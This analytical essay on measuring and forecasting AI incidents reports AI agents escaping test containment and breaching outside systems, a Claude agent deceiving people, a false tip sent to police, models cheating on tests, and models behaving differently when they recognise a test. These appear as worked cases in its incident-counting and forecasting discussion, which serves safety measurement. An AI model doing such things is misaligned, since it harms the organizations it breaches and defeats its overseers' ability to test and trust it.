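Only the second measures how dangerous each use is. The AIID added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, 109 between February and April 2026, and 148 in the next three months. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, writes that he spent part of the February to April period searching Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. The additions include Croatian videos from 2023 and 2024. A chart by entry date would show these as a rise in 2026. In a chart by event date, the figures for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

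The OECD monitor also replaced its older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024, and the OECD is still reclassifying earlier entries. A jump in the data around that month may be due to the new software rather than a change in incidents.

Wider use of AI would raise the number of incidents even if each use were as safe as before, and the OECD expects a surge for that reason in its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* If incidents at firms had also risen 2.3-fold, the number per firm using AI would be unchanged. But the number of firms using AI is a crude measure of use, because a firm that tried a chatbot in 2023 may now run thousands of agents.

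The monitor's website also reports incidents as a share of all AI news, and this share has fallen. It measures media attention, so a month with many stories about AI companies' stock prices can lower it even if there is no less harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses proportions to compare 14 themes. These show which themes are gaining coverage relative to others, but when one theme's share grows, the combined share of the others must shrink, even if the harm they cover has not.

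Unauthorized actions by agents should be counted per agent run, with runs grouped by what the agents had permission to do. If two breaches in 100,000 runs were followed by six in 600,000, breaches would appear in the news to have tripled, although the rate per run had halved. No public record gives these run counts across developers.

The share of breaches that are reported needs a separate check. Independent reviewers could read a random sample of logs every quarter and count how many of the breaches they find had already been disclosed. A cruder method is to compare the breaches a developer finds in its logs with those that outside organizations report. If the developer finds 30, outsiders report 20, and 10 appear on both lists, then the developer found half of the breaches outsiders noticed. This suggests that its 30 are about half of all breaches, for a total of about 60. The true number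 is probably higher, because breaches that outsiders notice are also easier to find in the logs.

### Counting the 2026 breaches

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how differently two databases can record the same event. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one record of it, *Incident 1604*. The OECD monitor has at least seven entries that mention it, from *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (21 July 2026) to *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (6 September 2026). The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD says that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event.

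Ten cases involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can serve as a worked record.

- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, entered a customer's account at the cloud company Modal Labs (the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026)), took over a German programming wiki and breached an Australian health department website. They also made unauthorized edits on Wikimedia's sites, according to *Profitable Panic*, a blog post that considers the alarm overdone.
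- Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests. *Profitable Panic* adds that another Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to a website about unsolved murders.
- A Claude agent deceived people during hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had permitted. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, groups this case with others in which models acted against real systems.

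Agents from Meta and Google also escaped their test environments, which would add to the count. How many of the ten qualify as events depends on the definition.

| What counts as an event | Number |
|---|---|
| Any unauthorized action that affected outsiders | 10 |
| Entry to private systems or files | 6 |
| Separate causes, if each organization's cases share one | 3 |
| A reported death or injury | 0 |

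The third row matters most for testing an indicator. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists one of Anthropic's breaches, which happened in a test Anthropic ran with a contractor, Irregular. The test's fictional target had the same web address as a real company, and the agent attacked that company. If a contractor reuses a faulty setup, each test can produce another breach, whichever developer's model is being tested, but all of those breaches are evidence of the same mistake.

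Observations within a single incident can also depend on one another. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had exchanged messages, so their decisions to join were hardly independent.

Suppose an indicator is in alarm for one six-month stretch of a two-year record, and all ten cases fall within that stretch. If the cases were independent, a worthless indicator would capture all ten with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about 1 in a million. If the ten cases came from three independent causes, the probability would be 1 in 64, and if they shared a single cause, it would be 1 in 4. Nearly everything about AI was rising in the spring of 2026, so an analyst could find many series that first crossed a threshold just before these breaches.

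### When it happened and when people learned of it

| Case | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's breaches of three organizations | From April | The public, on 30 July |
| Breach of the Australian website | June | The government, after 84 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The public, on 16 July |
| False tip about a murder | July | The police, on 7 October |

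The attack on Hugging Face was disclosed first, but at least two of the other incidents had begun before it. Ordering the incidents by disclosure date therefore makes a spectacular attack look like a warning of more to come. Disclosures probably cluster because one discovery prompts people to search for others. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports that the first cases led OpenAI to widen its internal investigation.

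The databases date some incidents by when they happened and others by when they were reported. Under the AIID's guide, the date of the event is preferred. Its editors worked out 11 July for the Hugging Face incident from the company's later statement, according to a note in AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604*. But the Anthropic breach in the contractor's test is dated 30 July, when the company disclosed it. The OECD monitor lists the June breach in Australia a second time, under 10 November, because the prime minister had announced a new AI regulator in response.

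An analyst should date events by when they happened and signs by when they became known. If the sign is "two or more breaches in the past three months", an outside forecaster on 1 July 2026 could not have known about Anthropic's breaches from April, so including them in the count for that date would be leakage.

Late disclosure also makes the latest months look safer than they were. Suppose four breaches happen every month, with one disclosed that month and one more in each of the next three. The record for the last four months will then show four, three, two and one, an apparent decline that could be attributed to any safety measure introduced in that time. The analyst can leave out the most recent months, or use past delays to scale up their counts if those delays have been stable, but in 2026 delays ranged from days to months.

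### Signs named after the event

After the breaches, people pointed to models that cheat on tests, models that notice they are being tested, and earlier minor breaches as warning signs. Each is plausible, but studying only cases that ended in a serious incident leaves out the false alarms. Judging a sign also requires knowing how often it appeared when no serious incident followed.

AI models commonly cheat on tests. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 on another. None of these 47 runs led to a publicly known breach of an outside system. The attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to cheat on a test, so counting that cheating as a warning would use part of the event to predict it. Earlier cheating by the same model would be a legitimate warning sign, but nobody seems to have published how often cheating occurred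 across all models and months.

One possible warning sign is a model writing in its reasoning that its task may be a test. Anthropic reported this in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model was right, since an audit is a test. No published figure appears to exist for how often models write this before a breach, or in ordinary work where nothing goes wrong. The remark could also indicate either higher or lower risk, since a model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may attack it more readily.

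Earlier minor breaches are one possible leading indicator of serious AI incidents. The AIID's additions for February to April 2026 include seven cases of agents or workflow tools going wrong, such as one that deleted a company's production database. If each such case starts a three-month alarm and several occur every quarter, the alarm never ends and cannot help predict when the next serious incident will come. A narrower indicator, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, might work better, but developers do not publish complete counts of those cases either.

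The agents that did not join the attack on Hugging Face, about 500 of the 1,200, may be a usable comparison group. Investigators with the logs could check whether cheating or remarks about being tested had been more common among the 700 that joined. The comparison would cover only one episode, and the agents influenced one another, but it would at least show how often each sign appeared in agents that did not take part.

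### Rates from controlled runs

Testers who run a model many times under fixed conditions know the exact denominator for an incident rate. AISI observed unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval is 4.0% to 14.6%. Unsanctioned actions are far milder than serious incidents, but 10 runs with them and 112 without are a better basis for testing a possible leading indicator than anything in the news.

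In an invented example, a remark about being tested appears early in 8 of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions and in 22 of the other 112. Unsanctioned actions then follow the remark in 8 of 30 runs, or 27%, about three times the overall rate. A sign unrelated to unsanctioned actions that appeared in 30 runs would have a 1 in 5,300 chance of doing this well. The result would pass the 5% test even if the analyst had tried 250 signs.

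Many tests end with no events at all. If each run has a probability p of an event, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about

3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is 3.0. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could still have nearly 3,000 events daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

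The limit is easy to misuse. A thousand runs may be ten tasks repeated a hundred times each. If the task decides whether the model misbehaves, the effective n is close to 10 and the limit is about 26%. A developer can also cause data snooping by retraining the model after each failure, repeating the same test and reporting only the final round, which has no failures. By then the model has adapted to those tasks, and the 3/n limit is valid only for tasks that are new to it.

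### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A model that refused a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, so a single yes-or-no result discards information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the highest p among far more requests than they tested.

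The method converts p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and applies extreme-value theory. If the upper tail of the scores is exponential (the case ξ = 0 of the formula for market falls), the highest score among n requests rises linearly with log n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a p of 1 in 1,000, and the riskiest in a thousand has a p of 1 in 100. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 3 to 2. Because ψ follows a straight line, −log₁₀ p falls to two thirds of its previous value with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. It becomes 1.33 for ten thousand requests and 0.89 for a hundred thousand, which gives forecasts for p of 4.6% and 13%. Before anyone had found a request likely to succeed, a developer would learn that one probably exists.

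Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were that close, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was typically off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

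Those errors would make a price forecast useless, but they matter less here because the quantity can vary over many orders of magnitude. A more serious limit is that the test requests and the "deployment" requests came from the same source, and there were at most a thousand times as many deployment requests as test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users ask for different things, or when attackers adapt to the model's refusals. They also forecast power-seeking choices with good accuracy, but only on multiple-choice questions, and they note that a model may behave differently when it can answer freely.

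*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses related methods to forecast the worst case for unseen requests. Its data are 7,725 requests, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, with 30% used for evaluation and 70% used to represent deployment. If paraphrases of the same original were in both sets, the test was easier than forecasting for new requests.

### When test rates apply to real use

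An analyst can apply a test rate to real use only if the tasks, tools, permissions and safeguards match those in the test, or if the analyst knows how each difference changes the rate. Hacking tests give models an unusual reason to break into systems, so the rate could be lower in real use. If 1% of real tasks resembled AISI's and the rest carried no risk, a rate of 8.2% would fall to about 0.08%. The rate could also be higher in real use, where people may give an agent passwords and leave it unwatched for days.

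The model must also behave the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. Suppose it recognized a test in half of the 122 runs and always behaved well in those. All ten unsanctioned actions then came from the other 61 runs, so the rate when the model does not recognize a test is 16%. A tester can look for this difference by making some runs hard to distinguish from real work and comparing the rates. The model's written reasoning is only a partial guide, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

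A rate also applies to only one version of a model. The next version is a different system, even if it has the same name, so the tester has to measure the rate again. Developers could check all these conditions by publishing a forecast from the test and comparing it with a random sample of real runs after release. This prospective test would include thousands of runs and take weeks instead of decades.

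### Harm thresholds written into law

Forecasters can use a legal threshold to define an event without tailoring the definition to an indicator. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

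Most of the 2026 breaches probably fall short of these thresholds. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places the takeover of the German wiki below the EU threshold. Hennis sells training in AI compliance and is not a regulator, but the case shows that a definition this strict may leave no events on which to test an indicator. One year without a catastrophe shows only that the rate is probably below three a year, by the same reasoning as the 3/n limit.

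An analyst could therefore register two definitions. The first uses the legal threshold and covers the event she wants to forecast. The second uses a lower threshold, such as any entry to a private system without its owner's permission, to give her enough cases to learn from. The nuclear industry uses near misses in this way. In both fields, the worst events may begin differently from the minor ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects. Such a definition is fairly stable, whereas commentators can change the meaning of "loss of control" to suit their arguments.

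Legal definitions can change too, because somebody has to decide what "serious" means and legislators can amend the law. New reporting duties also change the record. Australia's planned regulator will require rapid reports of incidents, so the number of known breaches there may rise when the duty begins, even if agents have become safer.

### Acting on an unproven indicator

None of the signs above has passed a fair test, yet a developer may have to decide whether to act on one tomorrow. The usual argument for acting is that a missed event could be very costly. Suppose that a serious incident has a 1% chance of occurring in any month, and that an indicator is in alarm for a tenth of the time. If it is real, an alarm raises the chance to 8%, but the developer thinks it is 90% likely to be worthless. During an alarm, the chance of an incident is

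0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%.

A precaution that would prevent the incident is worth taking if it costs less than 1.7% of the damage. So even an indicator that is probably worthless can justify action, provided the developer's 10% figure is sound and did not come from searching through hundreds of signs.

But in months without an alarm, the chance is still about 0.9%. If the precaution costs less than 0.9% of the damage, the developer should take it every month, whatever the indicator shows. The indicator changes the decision only when the cost is between 0.9% and 1.7% of the damage. A more costly missed event therefore strengthens the case for permanent precautions and makes a weak indicator matter less. For example, if an incident would cost $1 billion and cutting hacking tests off from the internet costs $1 million a month, the precaution costs only 0.1% of the damage, so the developer should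 take it with or without an alarm.

The OECD's post on uncertainty similarly advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread instead of relying on predicted probabilities. Weak indicators are most useful for precautions that are too expensive to keep up all the time, such as pausing a training run. Even for these, a developer can follow only a few indicators, because with 20 independent ones, each in alarm a tenth of the time, at least one is in alarm 88% of the time.

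Acting on an indicator also makes the indicator harder to test. If a developer stops every run in which it appears, and stopping prevents breaches, every warning will look like a false alarm. In a sealed environment with no real targets, testers can let a random half of the flagged runs continue and count how many end in an attempted breach.
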